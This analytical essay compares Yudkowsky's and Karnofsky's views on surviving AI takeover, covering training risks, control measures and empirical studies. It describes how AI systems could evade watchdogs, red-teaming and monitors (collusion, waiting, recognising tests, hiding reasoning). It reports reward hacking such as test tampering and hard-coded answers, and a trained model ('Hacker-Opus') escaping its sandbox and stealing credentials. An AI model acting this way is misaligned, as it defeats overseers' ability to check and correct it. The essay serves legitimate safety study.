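Commenters on Ladish's post objected that a card player knows what is in the deck, whereas in real life something that looks like an out may not be one, and the outs a person can think of may be a small share of those that exist. Someone who aggressively pursues the outs they know of may ruin other outs without noticing. One commenter thought this was why Yudkowsky had chosen the word "dignity", which suggests caution. Ladish replied that finding outs is no harder than finding ways to increase dignity, since both require some idea of how humanity could win. He admitted that he knew of no outs, and said he was working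 on things he thought an out might require.

The same commenter worried that a few readers might take the card game as permission for something drastic, because a very damaging plan is much easier to devise than one that solves alignment. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but said that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. His example was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, though its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people.

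Another critic disliked both slogans and expected that a hundred people playing to their own outs would often work at cross-purposes. A defender of "dignity" argued that it helps people choose between plans, because when two plans both appear to leave the chance of survival at 0%, a person may still see that one is more dignified. This works only if people's sense of dignity tracks the odds, and they can't check that when both chances look like zero.

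### Motivation and distress

The commenter AI_WAIFU opened with "Fuck. That. Noise." and argued that, whatever the odds, trying to help humanity die with dignity amounts emotionally to giving up. AI_WAIFU expected to fight less hard for that goal than for a future worth wanting, and did not want to survive and remember having adopted it.

Bensinger liked both the post and the comment. He thought Yudkowsky was guarding against people losing sight of reality, and AI_WAIFU against people losing motivation. Minds differ, he said, so people should try several attitudes and keep whichever works for them. He did not recommend "death with dignity" to everyone doing good work on the problem. This is sensible advice about motivation, but an attitude that feels motivating may also make a person overconfident, which is hard to notice in oneself.

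Reactions in the comments varied. One reader said the post had brought them to tears. Another wrote that they could not face reality without feeling terrible and were going out drinking. A third knew three people who had lost most of a day or more trying to stop thinking about it. In comments on his own post, Ladish mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail, though Ladish was unsure how common this was.

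Other readers felt calmer, or found that the post gave them a reason to act. One said the post and a technical report on alignment had finally convinced them that nobody knew what to do, and they set aside four days to see whether they could make any progress themselves. Another decided they could not leave the problem to the experts. A climate activist wrote that their movement had come to treat burnout as a primary threat, and had found that people don't need optimism to have the kind of hope that makes them act.

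In a later comment, one reader guessed that most people who entered the field in the year after April 2022 did so mainly because of the post. Another thought this quite unlikely. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, would not say "most", but reported that newcomers he met cited it more often than any other post. These reports cover only people who joined, not those who read the post and decided to do something else, so they can't show whether the post brought in more effort than it drove away.

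## Karnofsky's first stage: safe human-level AI without special effort

Karnofsky's story of survival has two stages. The first is what he called the initial alignment problem, which is to get to the first very powerful AI systems that are also safe. He pictured these systems as "human-level-ish", able to do roughly what people can, with different strengths and weaknesses, but not to greatly exceed them. He thought aligning them might be easy or not a problem at all, but might also be fiendishly hard. His argument only needs a decent chance that the easy case is true.

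### What has to go right in training

Karnofsky assumed that developers would keep training AI much as they did in early 2023. In generative pretraining, a model first learns to predict what comes next across an enormous amount of text. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, human judges score the attempts, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. He thought danger was likely by default with this training, but not certain, because the result depends on four things that are hard to predict.

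One factor is how accurately the judges reward good behaviour. Training teaches an AI to deceive people only if deception sometimes scores better than honest work. In his 2022 nearcast, Karnofsky imagined an AI that writes a program which secretly corrupts the development environment, so that the program seems to work better than it does. Judges who miss the trick reinforce the AI's habit of looking for tricks that will go unnoticed, but if they catch nearly all such tricks, training does little to encourage deception. Karnofsky thought moderate spending might achieve this. Companies could split tasks into pieces that people can check, or use AI systems to criticise each other's work, and they would have commercial reasons to do both.

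Even accurate scores don't determine which aim an AI learns, because different aims can produce the same behaviour in training. An AI that tries to do what its supervisor hopes for and one that tries to get the highest score will act alike until the two aims conflict. Karnofsky hoped that pretraining on human text would give a model a well-developed idea of what a supervisor hopes for, as most people would understand it. The model would also know what fooling a supervisor means. But fooling people is hard when they do even basic audits, and it may conflict with other habits the model has learned. With luck, the intended aim would be easier to learn, and a little reinforcement learning would bring it out.

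A lot also depends on whether developers reward outcomes or steps. In outcome-based training, the AI takes many unchecked steps to complete a long task and earns a reward if people like the result. In process-based training, people approve or reject each step. This could still teach an AI to do what people think they want rather than what they really want, but Karnofsky considered that much less dangerous than teaching it to produce good-looking results by any means available. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* (2023) suggests, more speculatively, that checking steps might also make an AI slightly less likely to learn the wrong goal. However, Karnofsky expected outcome-based training to be more powerful, and therefore likely to play a big part in the strongest systems.

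The last uncertainty is whether capable systems tend to become "maximisers", which pursue a single goal as far as possible and so have a use for power. The lucky answer is that they don't, and that a very capable AI can have a mix of drives without any overall ambition. Karnofsky considered this undecided, and said only that modern training was not clearly set up to produce maximisers. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he added in support of the lucky answer that more intelligent people did not seem to him more single-minded, and that he, like many people, didn't really know what he wanted.

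These four pieces of luck can partly substitute for one another. If capable systems don't tend to become ambitious, a company that accidentally rewards some cheating may get a system that cheats at its work but doesn't try to take over. So the story doesn't need all four to hold, unlike the kind of plan Yudkowsky warned against. But the four can also fail together. Long tasks that developers score only by outcome are harder to judge accurately, and they give an AI more practice at pursuing goals by whatever means work.

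In March 2023 Karnofsky thought the shortest path to transformative AI looked fairly good on these points. The most capable models had received a lot of pretraining and very little reinforcement learning. He could imagine such models becoming transformative with a few additions, such as greater scale, longer memory and the ability to delegate work to copies of themselves. He guessed that the situation would get worse, with more outcome-based training.

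### Three countermeasures

Karnofsky also listed some measures that might improve the odds without any new breakthrough, though he said they would need luck.

A company could train "AI watchdogs" to argue as convincingly as they can that other AI systems are dangerous, and to suggest how to make them less so. Human auditors would investigate a random sample of these claims in depth, and training would reward claims that were important and correct and discourage spurious ones. This works only as long as the auditors can tell which claims are correct, and Karnofsky expected that to become harder as AI advances. The watchdogs might also side with the systems they are watching. In notes that his interviewer read out in 2025, he imagined being an AI that wants to take over while three other AIs watch it and somebody probes its brain with some success. He thought he would find the takeover attempt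 pretty hopeless. He wrote that a system could evade all this by colluding with the others, but only if it were far above human level.

Another measure is red-teaming, in which people search for inputs that make a system misbehave and then train the misbehaviour away. But nobody can stage the most important test, a situation where the AI really could seize power. Karnofsky hoped that developers might find a way to simulate inputs they can't produce, a technique called relaxed adversarial training. He acknowledged that more advanced systems may detect signs that they are in training. Such systems may learn to behave well only when they detect those signs.

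Developers could also train an AI on its own internal states, for example by rewarding it when its internal computations suggest that it is being honest. Karnofsky thought this could build on existing research, such as a 2022 method by Collin Burns and colleagues for finding what a language model represents as true. The risk is that the AI learns to disguise its internal states, but Karnofsky thought this might be too difficult for a human-level-ish system, in which case the method would be good enough to get started.

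All three measures work less well against an AI that is willing to wait. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky said the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to do nothing suspicious, and to be helpful and honest while people put it in charge of more and more. Watchdogs and red teams would then find no bad behaviour, and inspecting the AI's internal states would probably not produce convincing evidence. His optimism about the first stage therefore relies heavily on training not producing such an AI.

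### Soares's argument that useful AI will be dangerous

MIRI's Nate Soares thought training probably would produce one. In late 2022 he sent Karnofsky notes on a draft essay, and the two argued at length on Slack. Soares later published the notes as *Truth and Advantage* (Soares, 2023). Karnofsky summarised the debate in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023), and Soares reviewed the summary. Soares was about 85% confident that training an AI to do research good enough to matter would make it dangerous unless developers took specific countermeasures, for which few ideas existed.

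The two men agreed that a powerful AI is dangerous if it pursues things that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources, keeping its options open and avoiding shutdown, and doesn't reliably avoid obviously unacceptable acts, such as releasing a bioweapon. They also agreed that developers would probably get this combination if they used mostly outcome-based training to push AI towards creative work beyond human ability. They disagreed about whether gentler training could avoid it.

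Karnofsky proposed an example designed to look safe. In it, a model about 1,000 times larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has learned from pretraining how to do the work of the best alignment researchers. Developers then use only about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly as a particular researcher, Alice, would. Both men accepted that a fully faithful imitation should be safe. Karnofsky said that if this method had at least a 20% chance of producing safe and powerful AI, then simply getting lucky was a realistic possibility. If the chance was 10% or less, he said, humanity would need big advances in areas such as interpretability, or better ways of training.

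Soares thought the method would fail because of the order in which the model would learn things. At first it would improve by picking up shallow facts about Alice, such as that she moves on to another neuron when she has finished examining one. Once those facts ran out, the model would have to predict Alice at the frontier of research, where she has no plan to follow. That would require habits of thought that work there: working out the larger goal, identifying and removing obstacles, and gathering knowledge that might be useful later. A model without these habits would produce work that looks like Alice's but doesn't advance the research. But the same habits would make it good at pursuing goals in general, and in thinking about its own goals it might arrive at strange ones.

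He expected its restraint to develop much more slowly. The training text contains many examples of people pursuing goals, but far fewer that show why decent people refrain from terrible acts. Alice doesn't murder strangers for their money, but neither would someone who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, because murder would be a bad way to get them. A model could therefore predict Alice's behaviour well while being wrong about her values. With later experience, an AI that is bad at gaining power can notice that it isn't gaining any and correct the error, but it would get no similar sign that its restraint is faulty.

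Karnofsky doubted both parts of this. Avoiding egregious acts is a much lower bar than sharing all human values, so he thought a realistic amount of training might be enough. He also thought an AI might do excellent alignment research while being dumb in many other ways and reflecting little on its goals. He said this second disagreement might be the more important one, because if research does require deep reflection, he would find it much less plausible that an AI could reliably avoid egregious acts.

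Neither man could point to much evidence. Soares said his confidence came from mentally playing both sides of a game in which one player describes how the AI would go wrong and the other describes training data that would have prevented it. Karnofsky wrote that someone who thought about the question in much more detail than he had might become about 70% confident in Soares's view. In his March 2023 reply, he repeated the figure and said he could imagine holding that view himself after a lot more thought, but he doubted that most people were in a position to be certain.

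This concession is compatible with Karnofsky's figure of more than 10%, even if takeover is guaranteed when Soares is right. At 70% confidence, there is a 30% chance that Soares is wrong, and about a third of those cases would have to end well to reach 10%. At Soares's own 85%, two thirds would have to. Soares said that his near-certainty of doom came from the many separate ways to fail, not from claims like this one.

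Other readers found weaknesses on both sides, and neither side had a decisive case. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* gave the argument much less weight than Soares did, but still called Karnofsky's example "pretty doomed". A later review of the post objected that Karnofsky seemed to rely on the imitation being bad. Even an accurate copy of a human might not be safe, since plenty of people would abuse unlimited power, and a poor copy might be useless for research. The reviewer was not sure any safe middle ground existed.

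Karnofsky suggested that Soares should change his mind if AI systems became the main contributors to serious alignment research while remaining silly in many ways, and if developers had trained them by methods not too different from those of early 2023. Karnofsky would change his own mind if AI often led good research in other sciences but produced nothing comparable in alignment. Soares was less optimistic about getting a clear signal, because he thought much of the alignment research that other people valued was hopeless. The test has also become harder to apply because training methods have changed a great deal since the two men agreed on it.

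### The growth of reinforcement learning

Karnofsky noted in 2023 that training an AI on the outcomes of long tasks was unwieldy, and that the most capable systems had not had much of this training. Reinforcement learning became far more prominent in late 2024, when OpenAI presented o1 and o3, which had used it to learn to reason at length before answering. The reviewer of the Soares discussion mentioned the models' success and wondered why Karnofsky had thought a small amount of reinforcement learning would be enough. By August 2026, researchers at Anthropic were writing about how hard it is to stop models from cheating during very large amounts of reinforcement learning. Karnofsky had guessed the direction correctly, but the limited use of outcome-based training, one of the favourable signs in his story, no longer held.

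Karnofsky remained hopeful in the July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he was working at Anthropic. He said he had always expected reinforcement learning to become important and had, if anything, expected a worse kind. He had imagined companies telling an AI to make money, giving it a very long time, and rewarding it for the result. In practice, they were mostly training AIs on fairly short tasks with easily checked answers, especially in coding. He thought an AI trained this way might learn to fake success without ever learning that accumulating money and influence brings reward.

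He compared this with evolution, which in effect gave each human about 80 years to have offspring by any means. Someone could spend the first 30 years gaining power and still be rewarded for it. An AI trained on programming tasks is more like a person who has spent a career as a software engineer. Such a person may have learned to cheat sometimes and play office politics, but probably hasn't learned to want to rule the world.

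This is why Karnofsky separates AI that is misaligned from AI that is "misaligned and power-seeking", a distinction he took from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He said that today's systems are clearly misaligned, since developers can't make them behave exactly as intended. His examples included Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which called itself "MechaHitler" after what he took to be an attempt to make it less "woke". But he saw few signs of systems trying to gain resources for themselves. He argued that most people also have some bad drives but still do useful work and follow the rules.

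The distinction makes Karnofsky's story easier to believe, because an AI can be safe enough without being fully aligned. But the story depends on tasks staying fairly short and narrow, and Karnofsky expected them to get longer, perhaps lasting days. He still thought the best argument for expecting power-seeking AI was that companies will eventually want systems good at open-ended, ambitious work. He hoped AI would be able to do most AI research before then, so automated researchers could work out how to do the more dangerous training safely.

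### Whether cheating spreads

Judges have turned out to be less accurate than Karnofsky's lucky case requires. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how AI agents often write the expected answers into their code or tamper with the tests that check their work, sometimes against explicit instructions that they mention in their written reasoning. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it closely resembles the corrupted development environment that Karnofsky imagined in 2022. Whether it threatens his story depends on what else a system learns when it learns to cheat.

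A model could learn general bad behaviour from a narrow fault in its training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of insecure code, and the models went on to give malicious advice and assert that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this effect "emergent misalignment". But Betley and colleagues trained their models to copy written examples, whereas reward hacking comes from reinforcement learning.

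In March 2026 Golechha, Black and Bloom, three researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied the reinforcement learning case in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four openly available models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes in the scoring. In one version, they described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the loopholes. Most of the models learned to cheat in at least one version, but general misalignment appeared inconsistently. In the runs for which they published detailed results, the models misbehaved at average rates of 2.3% to 14.8% across six tests.

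About four fifths of the worst model's 14.8% average comes from a single test, in which it framed a colleague in 71% of trials. It disrupted a monitoring system in only 3%. Some of the misbehaviour may have had causes other than the loopholes, because one of the smaller models became slightly more misaligned even when the researchers closed them.

Yudelson and Ivanov found even less spread from cheating to other misbehavior in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They used a more varied set of programming tasks and did not teach the models about the loopholes beforehand. Both of their models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, learned to cheat and also cheated more often on some tasks they had never seen. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing it. Yet both models scored close to zero on the same kinds of misalignment tests, apart from one monitoring test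 that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Yudelson and Ivanov also told GPT-OSS during training that cheating was terrible and evil, hoping that disobeying would make it misaligned more broadly, but this made no difference.

The same two models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them on bad examples instead, so they are not immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suspected that their models had learned a set of tricks rather than a bad character. They also warned that their training might have been too weak or too focused on software. Results also vary between model families. When EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on some exploits and tested them on others, GPT-OSS models cheated more whether or not they were asked to, but Qwen models cheated more only when asked.

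These results fit Karnofsky's distinction fairly well, since the systems cheat but mostly don't become broadly malicious. The largest experiment still shows how much harm cheating can do. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's own training environments, all known to be hackable. They thought a real training run could plausibly produce something like this if a company made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

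The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, went much further than faking test results. In simulated cybersecurity tests, including one based on the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI hosting company Hugging Face, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. It also gave advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack. But when there was no clear grader or reward, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek rewards beyond the task at hand.

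So Hacker-Opus was misaligned without showing any lasting ambition for power, as Karnofsky said might happen, but people still could not safely have left it to work alone. Karnofsky hopes to use human-level AI for alignment research, which often involves improving a score, and Hacker-Opus misbehaved in that setting. But the experiment left out precautions that companies already have commercial reasons to take. The experiment is strong evidence that the first stage needs some effort, but weak evidence that it needs extraordinary effort.

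Exact rates of misalignment deserve some caution. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight models trained on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. They also noted that the usual rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and thresholds. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an experiment in which a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the effect depended largely on differences in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

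### Systems that know when they are being tested

Reassuring test results are weaker evidence if a system can tell a test from real use. Qi and colleagues found it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything was wrong with Hacker-Opus. It could pass without hiding anything, because it behaved well in tests that offered no reward for behaving badly. A system that recognised tests and deliberately adapted to them would be even harder to catch.

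Some of the abilities this would take already exist. MIRI reports that several sources have found "metagaming" in AI models' written reasoning, meaning that the reasoning covers both the task and how evaluators will score the model. It also cites a March 2026 Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being evaluated while working on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Red-teaming is much less useful against a system that can reliably tell when it is being evaluated, and Karnofsky expected this problem with more advanced AI.

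Reading a model's reasoning helps only when the reasoning is honest. In one experiment, Golechha and colleagues penalised a model for moving too far from its original behaviour during training. It still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. It also scored lower on the misalignment tests than the version that reasoned openly about cheating. A developer who looked only at the reasoning and those scores could have mistaken it for the safer model.

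## Karnofsky's second stage: keeping dangerous systems rare

Even if the first stage goes well and at least one developer has human-level-ish AI that does useful work without trying to take over, someone else can still build a more dangerous system. Karnofsky called preventing this the deployment problem. One danger is that people will use the safe systems to build more advanced ones, perhaps by different training methods, and the countermeasures from the first stage will work less well on them. Powerful AI will also get cheaper, until somebody especially careless or malicious can afford to build it.

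In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky had assumed that the leading project would have to stop everyone else, a decisive intervention that people in the field call a "pivotal act". Karnofsky avoided the term because he thought things could also go well in other ways. He hoped that cautious developers would together be strong enough to contain the incautious ones. He compared their position to racing through a minefield, because they have to move fast enough that other people's AI can't overpower them but slowly enough that they don't cause a disaster themselves.

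### Three ways out

Safe human-level-ish AI would add an enormous amount of labour. It could do alignment research, gather evidence of danger and help enforce standards, but it could also speed up work on more dangerous AI. Karnofsky didn't think safety research would have to keep pace for long, since one big success might change the situation permanently, and he gave three examples of such a success.

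AI might help find a cheap alignment method that keeps working as systems get stronger. Karnofsky had in mind the sort of method that Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, was looking for in 2023. He thought interpretability was especially suited to automation, because AI systems could run large numbers of analyses to work out how a larger system works internally. Even fairly careless companies would have no strong reason to skip a cheap method, but it would not stop someone who wanted a destructive system.

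Another possibility is that AI systems help produce decisive evidence of the danger and help run a campaign that persuades governments to set up standards and monitoring. Enforcement might be very aggressive if one government or coalition had a lead in AI, because it could use that lead to stop other people's projects. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky added that AI might invent ways for parties that don't trust each other to verify and enforce agreements not to build unsafe systems.

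Karnofsky's last example was a change in computer security. AI might become so good at finding and patching holes in software that defenders overtake attackers, and people could then contain even extremely capable systems. In 2025 he also imagined something like an antivirus program that detects and stops dangerous AI in the wild. Patching software would not be enough, though, because a system could still talk somebody into letting it out.

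### Strength in numbers

In all three examples, misaligned systems end up rare compared with aligned ones. Karnofsky expected this advantage to reinforce itself. People and their aligned AI systems would use their greater numbers to push for measures to suppress the misaligned ones, and AI working throughout the economy would make it harder for a rogue system to escape and acquire resources. He granted that a heavily outnumbered minority might still cause a catastrophe, but he thought optimism was the right default.

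In the 2025 interview he raised the objection that 1% of the resources might be enough to destroy the world, even if 90% were on the good side. He answered that history offers very few examples of this, and that most places with police have the rule of law even though criminals are free of many constraints that bind the police. He pictured the most successful AI companies taking moderate precautions, a second group taking fewer, and some irresponsible parties taking none. He put the chance of a happy ending above 50% if most of the resources were on the good side.

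The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the most reckless company might have the best model, or that countries might hand military power to AI early because they feared falling behind. Karnofsky agreed that there would be a problem if the less responsible companies were not behind. His argument therefore depends on who leads, because the leader would not necessarily use alignment methods even if they took little effort.

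Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had argued the opposite before Karnofsky wrote his post. As Karnofsky read him, Byrnes assumed that there are fairly straightforward ways to cause mass destruction and that only draconian and frightening plans could stop them. If so, a few rogue systems would be enough to cause mass destruction, however many good ones existed.

The ratio of good systems to bad ones doesn't by itself determine the risk of catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 rogue systems each make one independent attempt at a catastrophe, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of working. The chance that every attempt fails is about 37%. If better defences cut the chance of success per attempt to 0.01%, the chance that they all fail rises to about 90%. These figures are the same whether the rogue systems are 1% of all AI or a tiny fraction of that. Having more good systems helps only if they prevent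 attempts or make each one less likely to succeed.

Karnofsky replied to Byrnes in a footnote that capable people who want to cause widespread destruction, even at cost to themselves, do turn up from time to time, but don't seem to have managed anything on this scale. The individuals who did the most damage built followings or controlled governments. This is reasonable evidence about people, but weaker evidence about the world Karnofsky was describing, where a human-level AI could give a lone attacker skills that earlier ones lacked.

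He also argued that a relatively small number of surviving humans could be enough to stop the misaligned systems, if aligned systems greatly outnumbered misaligned ones. This matters for what "success" means in his post, because a future in which most people die but the survivors keep control would count as avoiding an AI takeover, even though few people who worry about the end of the world would call it a success.

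Finally, Karnofsky thought that misaligned systems would be less likely to do damage if they expected to lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons to doubt this. A system that expects its developers to shut it down or delete it may prefer a small chance of winning to certain defeat. A system may also have a goal short of world takeover, or overestimate its chances. Early, clumsy attempts might even help Karnofsky's case, since they would demonstrate the danger while people could still stop them.

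Aligned systems can also be dangerous if they obey dangerous people. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world where many groups control obedient AGI that can improve itself, and where vicious people order theirs to attack first while better people hope for peace. In a later edit, it predicts that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before such systems spread. Karnofsky's post covers only AI takeover, so a war between obedient systems would not refute his estimate. But the possibility of such a war means that making rogue AI rare is not enough to make the world safe.

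### What three doubtful objections add up to

Karnofsky listed the three arguments he had most often heard that his picture was hopeless. AI might jump so quickly beyond human level that people have to align far stronger systems without first getting help from safe human-level ones. Human-level AI might already have ambitious misaligned aims, as Soares argued. Or attack might beat defence, causing a catastrophe even if most systems are aligned. He found each argument plausible but less than 50% likely to be right.

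Karnofsky expected a takeoff that was explosive by historical standards. He wrote that an analysis by the researcher Tom Davidson implied there might be only months between roughly human-level AI and something far more capable, but he thought that could still be enough time for a lot of work. Much would depend on whether AI research led mainly to more AI systems or to more capable ones. A population explosion of human-level systems seemed to him easier to manage, but he thought a more dangerous explosion in capabilities was more likely.

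The following table shows the chance that none of the three objections is right, for different assumptions about how they are related.

| Chance of each objection | Independent | Always true together | Overlapping as little as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34.3% | 70% | 10% |
| 40% | 21.6% | 60% | 0% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 0% |

Giving each of the three objections less than a 50% chance of being right is not enough to establish Karnofsky's figure of more than 10%. If each has a 40% chance, the chances add up to 120%, so the objections can cover every possibility between them. Someone can then consistently think that each objection is probably wrong and that at least one must be right. If the objections are independent, though, even estimates just under 50% leave slightly more than a 12.5% chance that all three are wrong.

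They may well tend to be true together. A rapid jump in ability would give a rogue system a larger advantage over its opponents, and if good research requires the habits of mind that Soares described, ability and ambition would grow together. This overlap raises the chance that all three objections fail. There is also some effect in the opposite direction, because a slow takeoff gives more people time to build dangerous systems, which makes it more important that defence works.

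The chance that the objections fail is also different from the chance of avoiding takeover. Suppose the first chance is 21.6%, and that even if the objections fail, humanity avoids takeover only half the time. If one true objection makes takeover certain, the chance of avoiding it is 10.8%, barely above Karnofsky's threshold. If humanity still has a 10% chance when at least one objection is true, the total is about 18.6%. Karnofsky thought uncertainty about takeover was the sensible starting point and that no one had made the case for certainty. He didn't calculate his figure from probabilities like these.

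### How long the window lasts

In the 2025 interview Karnofsky was more confident that there would be time to work with AI near human level. He recalled older charts that placed a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein so close together that AI would pass them all almost at once. He thought those charts had been proved wrong. By his estimate, AI passed the village idiot around GPT-4 in 2023, and researchers then had two and a half years to study systems that were capable enough to be interesting but couldn't take over. This is good evidence about progress towards human level, when people did most of the research, but weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most of it.

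Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examined when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. Better AI finds better algorithms, which make the next AI better still, but good ideas also get harder to find. In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

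The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculated that the condition holds if each additional point on the index raises the productivity of AI research and development by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared was about 9%, so the feedback was about three fifths as strong as the condition requires.

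The estimate relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and those vary widely. Technical workers in one survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview put the gain at roughly 4 times. Companies have published almost nothing about what they spend running AI for their own research. The 9% figure also seemed to be rising, and Cunningham and colleagues did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

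In the model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), research can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, so people might not notice when it starts. Improvements that companies share can also make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single company is. Progress can be rapid without self-amplification too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so unless companies choose to pause, the window could be short even if the feedback stays below the threshold for self-amplification.

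Karnofsky's hopes conflict here. As AI gets better at research, it can do more safety work in a month, but there may be fewer months to do it in.

### What AI could do in the time available

Karnofsky said in the interview that a few months with a large number of fast, human-like minds could produce "thousands, millions of person-years of work". The programme's written summary includes only the "millions". For scale, the roughly 117 people to whom Bensinger sent his 2021 survey would take between eight and nine years to complete a thousand person-years of work, and more than 8,500 years to complete a million. To fit a million person-years into three months, developers would need four million systems working at human speed, or 400,000 working ten times as fast.

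Even the smaller figure would transform the field if the work were good. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents can already do one useful kind of alignment research. They chose ten known faults, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and obeying harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small, openly available model. Each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents shared their results and could see which methods scored best, but they could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or see the test questions.

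For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on another test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly persisted when another AI probed the models in open-ended conversations. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults the humans worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150.

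The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results, which is more telling. On this sort of problem, people may already be most useful for deciding what to measure.

One further experiment came closer to Karnofsky's second stage, in which AI must help align something stronger than itself. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on this audit. The difference in ability between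 the two models was also tiny compared with the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from these attempts, but noted that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They also warned that the most serious faults may appear only after days of independent work. Each test would then take far longer than 30 minutes, and alignment research could fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

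More fundamentally, much alignment research can't be scored reliably. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argued that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to sabotage it. As with red-teaming, nobody can safely run the most important test, so researchers have to judge how much they can learn from weaker tests. Training AI on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice.

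Large amounts of research can make the problem worse. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expected AIs doing research to share more of their errors than human researchers do, because the AIs share training data and are often copies of the same model. A million person-years of work from copies of one system may therefore provide far less independent evidence than one would expect from that amount of work.

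In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but an AI developer who trusts a mistaken alignment assessment may release the dangerous system before anyone finds the error. This is a particular problem for a scalable alignment method, which people would have to trust on systems stronger than any they had tested. Automated research looks more promising for Karnofsky's other two ways out, because other researchers can try to reproduce a demonstration of danger and engineers can check whether a patch blocks a known attack.

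## Why the two sides draw different odds from the same facts

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky expected people to handle the danger about equally badly. Yudkowsky expected managers to ignore warnings, and Karnofsky expected safety standards that companies could game, methods that sometimes fail, and reckless people inside even the best AI companies. Yet Yudkowsky concluded that survival was nearly impossible, while Karnofsky concluded that luck might be enough. Much of the gap comes from three assumptions that neither man defended at length: which outcome needs a special argument, whether unknown facts are more likely to help or to hurt, and how much to discount a plan that looks workable.

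### Which outcome needs the argument

Karnofsky thought "luck could be enough" should be the strong default, and that anyone who expects doom has to argue against it. He reasoned that an AI takeover is a fairly specific event, while the pessimistic conditions he assumes allow many different futures. This is a good reason not to be certain of a takeover, but it doesn't justify his figure. Someone who puts takeover at 95% isn't certain of it either, and still leaves less than a 10% chance of avoiding it.

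Yudkowsky thinks survival is the outcome that depends on specific conditions, and he described alignment as a problem with "a small target to hit". Soares, who put the chance of ruin above 90%, explained the same view in 2022. People had told him he seemed to think humanity would thread a needle to reach catastrophe, and he answered that survival is the outcome that requires threading a needle. In his view, a leading organisation would need a workable strategy, enough time to carry it out, staff who could tell real alignment solutions from fake ones, and the ability to keep its discoveries from leaking. He accepted that nobody can simply multiply the chances of meeting each condition, since a more competent world would do better at all of them. But he thought the response to COVID-19 showed how little competence to expect.

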